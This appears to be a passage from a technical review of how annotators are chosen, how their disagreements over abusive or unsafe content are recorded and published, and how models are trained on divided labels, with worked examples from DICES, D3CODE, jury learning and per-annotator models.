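The better of two models scored between 0.70 and 0.90 on Uli, depending on the language and the question. It scored lowest on the question where annotators agreed least and highest on the one where they agreed most. The scores may therefore reflect how consistent the labels were as much as how well the model recognized abuse. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the model against majority votes, so the scores don't take into account the disagreements they had preserved.

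They cite a more direct comparison from 2016, in which systems trained on labels from feminist activists outperformed those trained on labels from amateurs. This result is encouraging, but activists who share a theory of sexism may simply label more consistently, which would make their labels easier to learn.

Some of the best evidence comes from Wikipedia, although Kuo and colleagues tested existing models and did not train new ones. ORES was trained on labels that Wikipedia editors gave deliberately. Its proposed replacement, Revert-Risk, was trained on records of which edits other people undid. The developers had found Revert-Risk better in almost every setting, but they measured how well it predicted those same reversals. When tested against labels from 12 editors, ORES did better, ranking a damaging edit above a harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk.

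In one case, an editor was removing vandalism, and the vandal kept undoing the repair. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that somebody would undo the editor's edit, but a filter built on that prediction would have flagged the person fixing the article. The editors and ORES both labeled the edit as not damaging.

This supports asking people what they mean by "damaging" instead of inferring it from their behavior. It does not show that co-written guidelines improve a model, because ORES was trained on labels from an older system in which one editor judged each edit alone. To test whether they do, researchers would need to train the same model twice on the same items, once with conventionally produced labels and once with labels from a co-designed process. Judges from the affected community who had worked on neither set would then need to compare the two models, since a test based on either set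 of labels would favor the model trained on it.

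## Choosing annotators and collecting their disagreements

Once a project team has settled on its categories, it still has to decide whose judgment to ask for. The same person might answer "Do you find this comment abusive?" and "Does this comment break the rules below?" differently. How the team should handle a disagreement between two annotators depends on which question they were answering.

### Asking for a view or imposing one

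*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they all apply a single view set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a platform that has to enforce one policy needs prescriptive ones. Prescriptive guidelines can get very long, as with the 300 pages that Facebook's moderators were using in 2021.

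Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, so a low kappa is a reason to stop and find the cause. Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement is part of what the project set out to measure, and a low kappa may only mean that people see the items differently. But careless work also lowers kappa, and it is harder to detect without a stated right answer to check it against.

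To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in three groups of 20 with different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa (version for many annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

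Annotators who had only the short definition disagreed about as much as those giving their own views, and on much the same posts. A project that gives annotators only a two-sentence definition is therefore likely to collect personal opinions and mistake them for applications of a rule. Röttger and colleagues think most language datasets have ended up this way, with labels that are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a policy.

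The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can set their own views aside when the instructions are detailed enough, but not that the instructions are right. In the running example, 80% of the targeted group but only 30% of everyone else find the comment abusive. Guidelines that excluded this kind of comment from the definition of abuse could produce near-perfect agreement on "not abusive". But because the guidelines are written down, members of the group can read them and object.

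### Who gets into the sample

Descriptive annotation works like an opinion survey and has the same sampling problems. In the running example, the targeted group makes up 20% of the population, and 40% of the whole population find the comment abusive. If a project draws n annotators at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.8ⁿ. The share of annotators who find the comment abusive will typically differ from the population's 40% by roughly the standard error, √(0.4 × 0.6 / n).

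| Annotators | Chance that nobody is from the group | Standard error of the 40% share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.4% | 0.10 |
| 100 | almost zero | 0.05 |

With five annotators, a third of such comments would get no label from anyone in the group they target. Publishing all five labels for those comments would not reveal that group's view, because the data never included it.

Stratified recruitment deals with this by setting a quota for each group. A random sample of 20 people would include about four members of the targeted group, which gives a standard error of 0.20 for the group's own share. If the project instead recruits ten people from the group and ten from everyone else, the standard error falls to 0.13. The estimate for the whole population becomes slightly less precise, because the sample has fewer people from the other 80%.

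Quotas also change the vote. In the sample of ten and ten, about eight members of the group and three of the others will call the comment abusive. That is 11 out of 20, or 55%, so the majority label flips from "not abusive" to "abusive" although nobody's opinion has changed. To recover the population's view, the project has to weight each group by its real size:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

Stratified recruitment is a good way to learn what each group thinks. But if a project then takes an unweighted majority vote, the choice of quotas can determine the label when the groups disagree.

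### DICES: many annotators for each conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used quotas to recruit annotators for a study of whether people agree on what makes a chatbot safe. The annotators rated conversations of up to five turns in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one part of the dataset, 123 annotators in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for about ten people in each of the 12 combinations of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. After they removed 19 people for poor-quality work, the remaining 104 included 49 from Generation Z, the youngest group, but only 28 millennials and 27 older people. In the other part, a pool of 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 sets of ratings.

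With that many annotators, a single conversation can show a division that five labels would miss. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators.

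Experts in trust and safety also rated the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the annotators' majority on 34% of them. On 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". Since these experts also write the company's rating guidelines, they may have been applying a policy while many of the other annotators were giving an opinion. If so, the gap shows how far the policy is from public opinion and doesn't necessarily mean that either group made mistakes.

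Comparing groups one at a time can mislead, because a group of 20 people might include several unusually strict raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, therefore analyzed the ratings with a statistical model that gives each annotator and conversation its own baseline before estimating the effect of group membership. They had 252 annotators across both parts of the data.

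Race or ethnicity alone made no clear difference once Homan and colleagues held other characteristics constant, and the evidence for an effect of gender alone was weak. The combination of the two mattered more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. In the results section, each step up in age is associated with 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but in a figure and the discussion, younger annotators chose "unsafe" more often.

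Some of the most striking results come from very few annotators. The estimated chance that an Indigenous annotator would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, a much steeper rise than among White annotators. But only ten annotators were Indigenous, and the category included peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Mexican Indigenous groups. The models that allowed for combined effects, such as race with gender, also predicted ratings only about as well as simpler models. It seems safest to treat these combined effects as hypotheses to test with new annotators.

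These results have even been reported inconsistently. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025) cites research on intersectionality as showing that *South* Asian women were 53% less likely than White men to rate a conversation *safe*. In Homan and colleagues' paper, the 53.5% figure is for a different group and the opposite rating.

### D3CODE: many countries, few annotators for each comment

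DICES covers two countries, while *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers 21. It recruited 4,309 people from eight regions to rate how offensive 4,554 English-language social media comments were. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people in every region rated each comment, or at least 24 people in all.

Men and women could each make up at most 60% of a region's annotators, and at least 15% were supposed to be 50 or older, since older people are harder to find on crowdsourcing platforms. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 53 of the 530 annotators (10%) were 50 or older.

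Davani and Prabhakaran report that regions differed substantially, with annotators in the Global South tending to be more sensitive to offensive language. To find out why, they also had every annotator complete a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern, such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Two of them, care for others and purity (avoiding what is degrading or contaminating), accounted for a significant part of the regional differences.

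Three people can't represent a region's opinion of one comment, so D3CODE is better for comparing regions across thousands of comments than for studying a single comment. It also can't be used to estimate how often people disagree about ordinary comments, because Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments for having divided earlier annotators and another 40% for mentioning gender, sexual orientation or religion. All the annotators had to report that they read and wrote English well, so in many countries they are more educated or better traveled than their neighbors.

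Half of the participants saw a short definition of "extremely offensive" language, and half relied on their own. The definition probably did little to make participants apply a common standard, judging by the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

### Dividing a fixed budget

DICES and D3CODE divided their labels between items and annotators in opposite ways, and most projects can afford far fewer labels than either. With 10,000 labels, a project can have five annotators label each of 2,000 comments, or 100 annotators label each of 100 comments. The first option covers far more kinds of abuse, while the second shows reliably how opinion divides on each comment.

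Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to find out how to split labels between more items and more annotators per item so that a test is more repeatable. They simulated annotators whose answers followed the patterns in several real datasets, including DICES and D3CODE, and two models, one that answered just as the annotators did and one with some random noise mixed in. They then checked whether a given number of labels would reliably show that the model without noise was better. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 annotators per item.

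The answer depended on how they scored the models. The table gives the smallest total that separated the two models reliably when 30% of the weaker one's answers came from noise, with the division of labels that worked best at that total:

| Annotators modeled on | Scoring against the majority label | Scoring against the full spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Social media toxicity data | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
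| DICES | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| D3CODE | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

To test only whether a model matches the majority, a project should label many items a few times each. Testing whether a model captures the range of opinion takes many annotators per item, but may take fewer labels in total. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for general readers, says the usual one to five annotators per item are often insufficient and recommends more than ten. That advice suits the right-hand column, but one or two annotators per item did best in the left-hand column.

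In the right-hand column, a thousand labels at 120 per item cover only about eight comments. The simulation can work with eight because it draws every comment from the same distribution, but eight real comments could not cover slurs, sarcasm, coded insults and threats in sensible proportions. Repeating the test on them might produce the same winner every time without showing much about how the models handle abuse. Pandita and colleagues have not checked their results by collecting new data, which they say was beyond their budget.

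Other recent work also mostly supports using more annotators than usual. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that about 20 annotators per item are enough to reliably trace a split in opinion to particular groups of annotators, and that more add little. However, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large enough budget and under certain assumptions about comparing two options, new items can be more useful than extra labels on old ones.

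*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide people and fewer to the rest. With 10,000 labels, a team could have five annotators label each of 1,000 comments, then use the other 5,000 labels to have 20 more annotators label each of the 250 comments that drew the most disagreement. The running example would very probably show a split in the first round, since five random annotators would all agree on it only about 9% of the time.

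This plan can miss the views that matter most, those of the people a comment targets. If the targeted group made up only 5% of the population, and 80% of them but only 5% of everyone else found a comment abusive, five random annotators would all judge it not abusive about 63% of the time, and it would never reach the second round. Using a model to predict which items will be divisive has a similar weakness, because the same 2026 study found that models often underestimate disagreement on items where people hold opposing views. Sending a few randomly chosen comments to extra annotators would help to show what the first round misses.

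### Groups are a rough guide to views

Quotas by age, race or country are based on the idea that people in the same group have had similar experiences and will notice similar things. This is partly true. But even in the running example, where the groups differ greatly by assumption, most of the people who find the comment abusive are outside the targeted group, and one in five members of the group do not find it abusive. Someone who knew only an annotator's group would often guess their label wrong.

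Davani and colleagues collected moral values partly for this reason. When they sorted annotators into six clusters by moral concerns, annotators from each region were spread across the clusters, in proportions that differed by region, so people from one region didn't all share a moral outlook. A project studying how values affect judgments of offense would learn more by asking annotators about their values than by inferring them from their country.

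The categories can also be too broad to mean much. Homan and colleagues merged four Middle Eastern or North African annotators with two who preferred not to give their race and one who had chosen "other". This group of seven was an estimated 2.6 times as likely as White annotators to give a rating other than "safe", but its members share no culture or history that could explain the result. Merging small groups protects their privacy and dropping them simplifies the statistics, but either choice leaves the analysis without separate results for the people whom quotas were meant to include.

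Demographic quotas are still useful because a team can set them before it knows anything about people's views, and they prevent the worst omissions. They are much less useful for explaining why annotators disagree.

### Sending items to people who know the context

Another approach is to recruit annotators for what they know and match them to items. Munir (2026), in *Reclaiming the Loop*, uses the term "allocation gap" for the mismatch between annotators and the material they label, and proposes assigning items partly by annotators' identities. For example, a comment in Nigerian Pidgin would go to people who speak it, and a joke about wheelchairs would go to wheelchair users. Gao and colleagues in effect did this by hand when they grouped annotators by country and asked them to bring local news reports.

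Munir and colleagues report that a study of hate speech in conflict zones found disagreement of up to 71%, and they argue that only discussion among local experts can resolve such cases. That may be too strong, since local experts can belong to opposing sides. But local context can still matter a great deal, because an outsider who doesn't recognize a coded threat can't contribute a useful minority opinion about it.

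Matching has two drawbacks. If only members of the targeted group label comments about that group, researchers can't compare their judgments with other people's, and those members also have to read most of the abuse. A sensible compromise would be to reserve some of each item's annotator slots for people who know the context, fill the rest at random, and let anyone decline.

Davani and Prabhakaran describe a version that does not fix the groups in advance. As labels come in, a program searches for groups whose members agree with one another more than with outsiders, and the project then recruits more annotators from those groups. In simulations, this caught more of the safety problems that minority groups had flagged without adding many false alarms. The method depends on the first batch of annotators including enough people from each group for the pattern to show.

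### Recording reasons and doubt

Asking annotators to explain a label can show whether they slipped, filled a gap in the guidelines or made a considered judgment. Three people might call a comment "not abusive", one because it quotes somebody else, one because it seems mild and one because the target is a politician. Only the second reason is a view about how much the comment hurts. The other two depend on rules that the guidelines should probably state.

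DICES annotators answered 16 separate questions about matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, so each "yes" also indicated why they thought the conversation unsafe. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI-generated images in its DIVE dataset. Annotators recruited from combinations of demographic groups rate harm on a five-point scale and give specific reasons when they judge an image unsafe.

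For prescriptive work, the most useful reason to record is the rule the annotator applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording this for every label, since projects normally lose track of which guideline led to each label. The team could then notice when two annotators chose the same label under different rules, a possible problem that a count of agreement would miss. If the policy later changes, the team can also find the labels that depended on the old rule.

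Annotators also need a way to say that they don't know. DICES offered "unsure" as an answer, and about 6% of its overall ratings were "unsure". Annotators were probably unsure more often than that, because a single "yes" on any question made the overall rating "unsafe", no matter how many other questions they had answered "unsure". Homan and colleagues coded "unsure" as halfway between "safe" and "unsafe", which suits an annotator who finds a conversation borderline but not one who doesn't understand it.

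D3CODE instead let annotators say they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region around China. This is surprising, since more people in North America and Oceania speak English as a first language. Perhaps annotators elsewhere were less willing to admit confusion after being hired for their English, although Davani and colleagues did not test this. They removed these answers from their later analyses, so the regions where people admitted confusion most often lost the most ratings. A form that separates "I don't understand", "I need more context" and "it could go either way" would lose less information.

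### What 346 papers leave out

Munir and colleagues reviewed how researchers choose annotators. They started with 30,897 papers from seven conferences, filtered them by keyword to 3,043, and screened titles and abstracts to get 489. They read those in full and kept the 346 in which annotation was a substantial part of the work. Three researchers then grouped the papers by recurring themes.

One theme in the review by Munir and colleagues is that papers seldom make clear who the annotators were and what experience they brought. Projects often treat annotators as interchangeable and choose them for speed, past accuracy and agreement with others. Projects that record identity may reduce it to two genders and a few races. Munir and colleagues don't count how many papers leave out annotators' identities, so their review is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

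It found that 252 of the 346 papers (73%) focused on the Global North and 35 (10%) on the Global South. The rest covered both, focused on another region or did not specify. Munir and colleagues argue that this makes Western norms the standard for everyone. In one of their examples, people from a region often flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders might label the same depictions "representative". They also cite an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable.

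These percentages describe leading English-language conferences, where work from richer countries is already common, and the review excluded workshops, regional conferences and journals. More than half of the 346 papers came from two conferences on how people use computers. Only 18 came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference whose 16,453 papers went through a stricter keyword filter than the rest. As a result, the review probably overrepresents research on the social side of annotation. The themes are a good list of things that can go wrong, but they can't show how often each problem occurs.

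### When disagreement costs money

Working conditions affect whether annotators give their real opinions. Munir and colleagues describe "performative alignment", in which workers who fear losing their pay suppress their own judgment and guess "what the requester wants". Their evidence includes interviews and field studies with data workers, many in the Global South. One study they cite, by Varanasi and colleagues in 2022, concerns low-income women doing crowd work. Some women in South Asia annotate in secret because of expectations at home, which makes it hard for them to dispute a rejected task with a client.

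A common way to check quality is to compare each annotator with the majority, and some clients refuse to pay for labels that differ. Suppose a project assigns five people to the comment in the running example and pays only those who match the majority. An annotator from the targeted group finds it abusive. If the other four are a random draw from the population and answer honestly, the annotator's chances are:

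- **Answering "abusive":** at least two of the other four must agree, which happens 52% of the time.
- **Answering "not abusive":** at least two of the other four must say the same, which happens 82% of the time.

Answering honestly therefore cuts expected pay by more than a third. If everyone in the group learned this and switched, the share of "abusive" labels would fall from 40% to 24%. The data would look better, because two random annotators would agree on the comment 64% of the time, up from 52%. Storing every label separately would not recover the opinions that the group had withheld.

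Quality checks can have a milder version of this effect even when nobody loses pay. Homan and colleagues looked for annotators who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or worked at suspicious speeds, and inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. The inspection is a safeguard, but a person with an uncommon perspective would also disagree often. Going by the published totals for the 350-conversation part of DICES, the screening removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been more careless, but a project should check who its screening removes before it compares groups.

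D3CODE used a safer method, mixing five plainly inoffensive comments into each person's set and removing anyone who failed a check on them. This catches people who click at random but doesn't penalize unusual opinions on contested comments, as long as the five really are inoffensive in all 21 countries.

Munir and colleagues recommend paying annotators for their time rather than per item, and letting them refuse work without hurting their ratings. They cite an estimate that workers spend 33% of their time on unpaid tasks such as searching for work, which gives anyone paid by the item a strong reason to hurry. Hourly pay can reward slowness, so a project would still need checks. Davani and colleagues say they paid above the usual market rate for a task that took a median of 13 minutes. Homan and colleagues say their contractors' wages complied with living-wage laws but, citing privacy, don't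 give the amount. None of these studies paid similar annotators under different rules and compared their labels, so it is hard to say how much disagreement is lost when annotators paid by the item hurry.

### Publishing the labels without exposing the people

A project that gets honest answers holds a record of what particular people think about race, sex, religion and politics. Prabhakaran and colleagues have argued for releasing annotators' individual labels so that people who use the dataset later can see whose views a majority vote hides. Replacing names with numbers isn't enough to protect the annotators, because a few background details can identify someone.

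The 104 annotators in DICES included 13 multiracial people. Dividing them by three age groups and two genders leaves about two people per combination. A colleague who knew that one of them had taken part might be able to identify their row and see their answers about all 350 conversations. D3CODE records more about each annotator, including moral values and social status, but its much larger pool makes any one person harder to find.

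Both projects limited what they collected. Aroyo and colleagues asked for demographic details in an optional survey after the work, with a "prefer not to answer" choice for each question. Davani and colleagues let people describe their gender in their own words but did not set a quota for nonbinary annotators, because recording that information would be unsafe in many countries. Only 41 of the 4,309 annotators are listed as neither men nor women, which is too few to conclude much about this group in any region.

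A project can reduce the risk further by using broad age bands, giving each annotator a new number in every dataset, and keeping background details in a separate file that researchers must apply to use. It can also publish totals for each group, such as "8 of 10 in the targeted group and 3 of 10 others". Totals reveal less about individuals, but if a small group is unanimous, a total such as "3 of 3" shows how everyone in it answered.

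Each of these measures makes the data less useful for research. In DICES, race and gender were more informative together than separately, and a release that listed them only in separate totals would have hidden this. Since a dataset can't be recalled once people have copied it, the project should agree with its annotators on how much detail to release before they start, when they can still decide what to disclose or whether to take part.

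## Training models on labels that disagree

A project can keep every annotator's label and still train an ordinary single-label model by taking a vote just before training. To use the disagreement, developers have to change what the model predicts. It could predict how opinion divides on a comment, how each annotator would label it, or how a chosen group of annotators would. Researchers had worked out most of these methods by 2022, and studies from 2025 and 2026 show more clearly when they work.

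### Predicting how opinion divides

The simplest change is to replace the majority label with the soft label, the share of annotators who chose each category. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy between those shares and the model's predicted probabilities:

loss = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of annotators who chose category k, and qₖ is the probability the model assigns to k. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to a category that many annotators chose.

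With two categories, let p be the share who answered "abusive" and q the model's probability for it:

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

At the lowest point, the slope with respect to q is zero:

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 0

This gives p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), so q = p. The curve bends upward everywhere, so the loss is lowest when the model's prediction equals the annotators' distribution. The same holds for any number of categories, because the loss splits into two parts:

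loss = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ + Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

The model can't change the first part, and the second is zero when q matches p and positive otherwise.

In the running example, 40% of the population find the comment abusive. The table compares the loss for several predictions:

| Model's probability of "abusive" | Loss with the soft label (40%) | Loss with the majority label ("not abusive") |
|---|---|---|
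| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 40% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 10% | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 1.848 | 0.010 |

When a model is trained on the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label. Training on the soft label instead gives near-certainty a much higher loss than a 50% guess.

A model trained on majority labels can still be uncertain, because votes on similar comments can go either way. Trained on many such votes, it will settle near a 35% probability of "abusive" with three annotators per comment, and near 15% with 25. Adding annotators therefore reduces how much of their disagreement a majority vote passes on to the model.

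Basile and colleagues describe a simple method in which developers repeat a comment in the training data once for each annotator's label. This gives nearly the same result as soft labels, because the average loss over the copies equals the soft-label loss. The only difference is that comments with more annotators have more weight in training.

In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) tested soft labels on hate speech, abuse of chatbots, irony and the stance of news articles. They measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the annotators', with zero meaning a perfect match. For one of their two language models, soft labels cut this distance from 0.388 to 0.052 on hate speech and from 0.655 to 0.134 on irony. On abuse, where annotators disagreed least, it fell only from 0.138 to 0.127. The soft-label models were less confident than majority-trained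 ones about irony and stance, which seems right for material that divides people.

The comparison leaves out items without a majority label, which are some of the most divided. Muscato and colleagues also converted votes into soft labels with softmax, which turns any list of numbers into shares that add up to one. If they applied it to vote counts, a vote of four to one became 95% to 5% instead of 80% to 20%. A model trained on that target would learn to understate the minority's share.

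Even an accurate soft label shows only what share of people disagree. In the running example, the label would still be 40% if the people who found the comment abusive were spread evenly across the population. And if the platform removes only comments that score above 50%, the model's decisions will follow the majority vote after all.

### One output for each annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept the annotators separate. Their model starts with BERT, a language model that turns a text into 768 numbers. Each annotator then has a small output layer that turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. Training minimizes the total error over the labels that exist:

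loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, qⱼ(xᵢ))

Here yᵢⱼ is annotator j's label for text i, qⱼ(xᵢ) is the prediction from j's output layer, and ℓ is the error on one label, usually cross-entropy. The inner sum includes only annotators who labeled the text. Every label also helps train BERT, which all the output layers share. The trained model predicts a label for every annotator, including those who never saw the text.

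They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labeled for hate speech, about three to a post. To compare it with single-label practice, they took a majority vote over the 18 predictions and checked it against the annotators' majority label. Precision in the table is the share of flagged posts that the majority label also called hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged:

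| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.495 | 0.688 | 0.573 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 0.640 | 0.461 | 0.535 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared BERT, one output layer per annotator | 0.590 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 22.3 minutes |

The shared model predicted majority labels better than the model trained on them. One likely reason is that majority labels are inconsistent. Two posts with the same slur can get opposite majority labels because different annotators labeled them, while each annotator's own labels are more consistent.

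The shared model had a higher F1 and raised fewer false alarms, but it also missed more hate speech. When the two models disagreed about a post that most annotators had labeled hateful, the majority-trained model was correct roughly three times as often. A platform trying to protect the people under attack might reasonably prefer the majority-trained model despite its lower F1.

When the 18 predictions for a post differed widely, the real annotators had usually disagreed too, and the spread of predictions tracked that disagreement better than the majority-trained model's confidence did. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, the spread averaged 0.170 for posts the model got wrong and 0.049 for those it got right, so a platform could send posts with a wide spread to a human moderator.

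The method needs many labels from each person. On the GoEmotions data, where 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, the shared model did worse than the majority-trained one on four of six emotions. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion, so their output layers had no examples of it. Davani and colleagues then removed the 29 annotators, though doing so can also discard the minority views the method is meant to preserve. After the removal, the shared model did better on four of the six emotions, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

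Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, applied a similar design to 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators had labeled for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. BERT with no information about the annotators predicted their individual labels with an average F1 of 0.626. Adding three numbers per annotator, which raise or lower the chance of each category, increased the average F1 to 0.668. Giving each annotator a full output layer increased it to 0.728.

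The three-number version performed about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced the learned numbers with counts of how often each annotator used each category. Much of its gain therefore probably comes from differences in threshold, as with two annotators who rank comments identically but use different cutoffs. The full output layers improved performance further, which suggests that the annotators also reacted differently to particular content.

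However, when Ren and colleagues averaged the 23 predictions to get one label per tweet, the model with full output layers did substantially worse than BERT trained on merged labels. They attribute this to gaps in the data, because some annotators had no tweets in common and the average therefore included guesses about how people would label material unlike anything they had labeled before. For a project that needs one label per item, modeling each annotator first may not improve that label.

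### A vector for each annotator

An output layer for yes-or-no labels on top of BERT has about 1,500 adjustable numbers per annotator, which is far too many to learn from 20 labels. A cheaper design describes each annotator with a short list of numbers, called a vector, and uses one shared network to combine it with the numbers for the text:

q(y | i, j) = softmax(φ(hᵢ, eⱼ))

Here hᵢ represents the text, eⱼ is the annotator's vector, and φ is the shared network. Training adjusts the vectors and the network together to minimize the same total error as before. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, credits this design with making it practical to model thousands of annotators who each supply few labels.

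Suppose an annotator's vector had only two numbers, one for how readily they flag any comment and one for how strongly they react to comments about the targeted group. Twenty of their labels might be enough to estimate both, because the shared network would already have learned from other annotators' labels which comments are about the group. Real vectors have more numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance.

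The method reveals little about a person who has labeled nothing, because that person's vector hasn't been trained. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Deng and colleagues in which predictions using annotator vectors were no better than predictions from the text alone for people absent from the training data.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used annotator vectors to let developers decide whose predicted labels count. The procedure is:

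1. The developers fill a jury, usually of 12 seats, by saying what sort of person should sit in each. They can choose any characteristic that the dataset records, such as gender, race or politics.
2. A program draws annotators at random who fit the description.
3. The model predicts how each of them would label the new comment.
4. The program takes a vote of the predicted labels, or an average if the labels are scores.
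5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with many juries, and reports the median jury's decision and how often the juries differed.

Gordon and colleagues' model combines vectors for the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups, using a type of network also used in systems that predict how a customer would rate a film. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each. The ratings came from 17,280 annotators, most of whom had rated only 20 comments.

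If half the seats go to the targeted group in the running example and the model predicts everybody correctly, the expected share of "abusive" votes is:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

This reverses the majority label, as recruiting equal numbers from the two groups did, but the result is close. About 53% of such 12-person juries would vote "abusive", a quarter would tie, and the rest would vote "not abusive". The median jury's verdict is "abusive", but developers would see from the reported split that another jury could easily have voted the other way.

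With recruitment quotas, a project has to choose the mix of annotators before collecting any labels. Jury learning lets developers change the mix afterward or use a different jury for each topic. They can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. However, a jury can only include kinds of people whom the project recruited in reasonable numbers and whose characteristics it recorded.

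The jury model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. Some of that gap was inevitable, because the standard model gives one answer per comment and can't match five people who disagree. That limitation less easily explains why the jury model also predicted the merged rating better, with an average error of 0.27 against 0.41.

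Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of nonbinary people found among the dataset's annotators. Using them changed 14% of the classifications. The study shows that the choice of jury affects classifications, but it does not show that the new ones were better. The researchers also predicted the jurors' responses to the new comments instead of asking them. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) warns that people might use predictions like these instead of consulting the population concerned.

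### Showing a model someone's past labels

Large language models can also predict an individual annotator's labels without further training. Developers write a prompt containing comments the annotator has already labeled, along with those labels, and ask the model how the same person would label a new comment. Adding an annotator takes only a few labeled examples.

Predicting each annotator's labels from that person's own examples can get expensive, because 100 annotators and 1,000 comments require 100,000 predictions. If the examples have little bearing on a new comment, the model may predict what most people would say instead.

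There is little direct evidence for this method. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tried language models in preliminary experiments for *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* but dropped them because they cost too much and did no better than existing methods. These experiments don't settle the question, especially while language models are improving so quickly.

They had more success with TabFM, a model pretrained on tables instead of text. To predict one annotator's ratings, they gave it other people's ratings of the texts that annotator had rated, with the annotator's own ratings as the answers. It did relatively well without any tuning. But this version relies on other people's ratings of the same text, so it is better at filling gaps in a dataset than at predicting ratings of a new comment.

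Henderson and colleagues provide related evidence about which examples to choose. They used a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others say whether the writer was in the wrong. Their data had about 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 people, who had also written 3.6 million other comments in the forum. They trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the dispute and some of that person's other comments:

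| Comments from the same person | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 0.560 |
| 5 chosen at random | 67.1% | 0.581 |
| 5 most similar to the dispute | 71.4% | 0.626 |
| 30 most similar to the dispute | 68.8% | 0.592 |
| All | 65.9% | 0.559 |

A few relevant comments helped more than a long record, probably because the rest diluted them. The comments came from the same forum, so many of the relevant ones may have contained the person's verdicts on similar disputes, which would make them close to past labels. The same approach might work for choosing examples for a language model, but Henderson and colleagues did not test that. Even the best result is modest, because a program that always cleared the writer would be right about 70% of the time.

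### Whether demographics add anything

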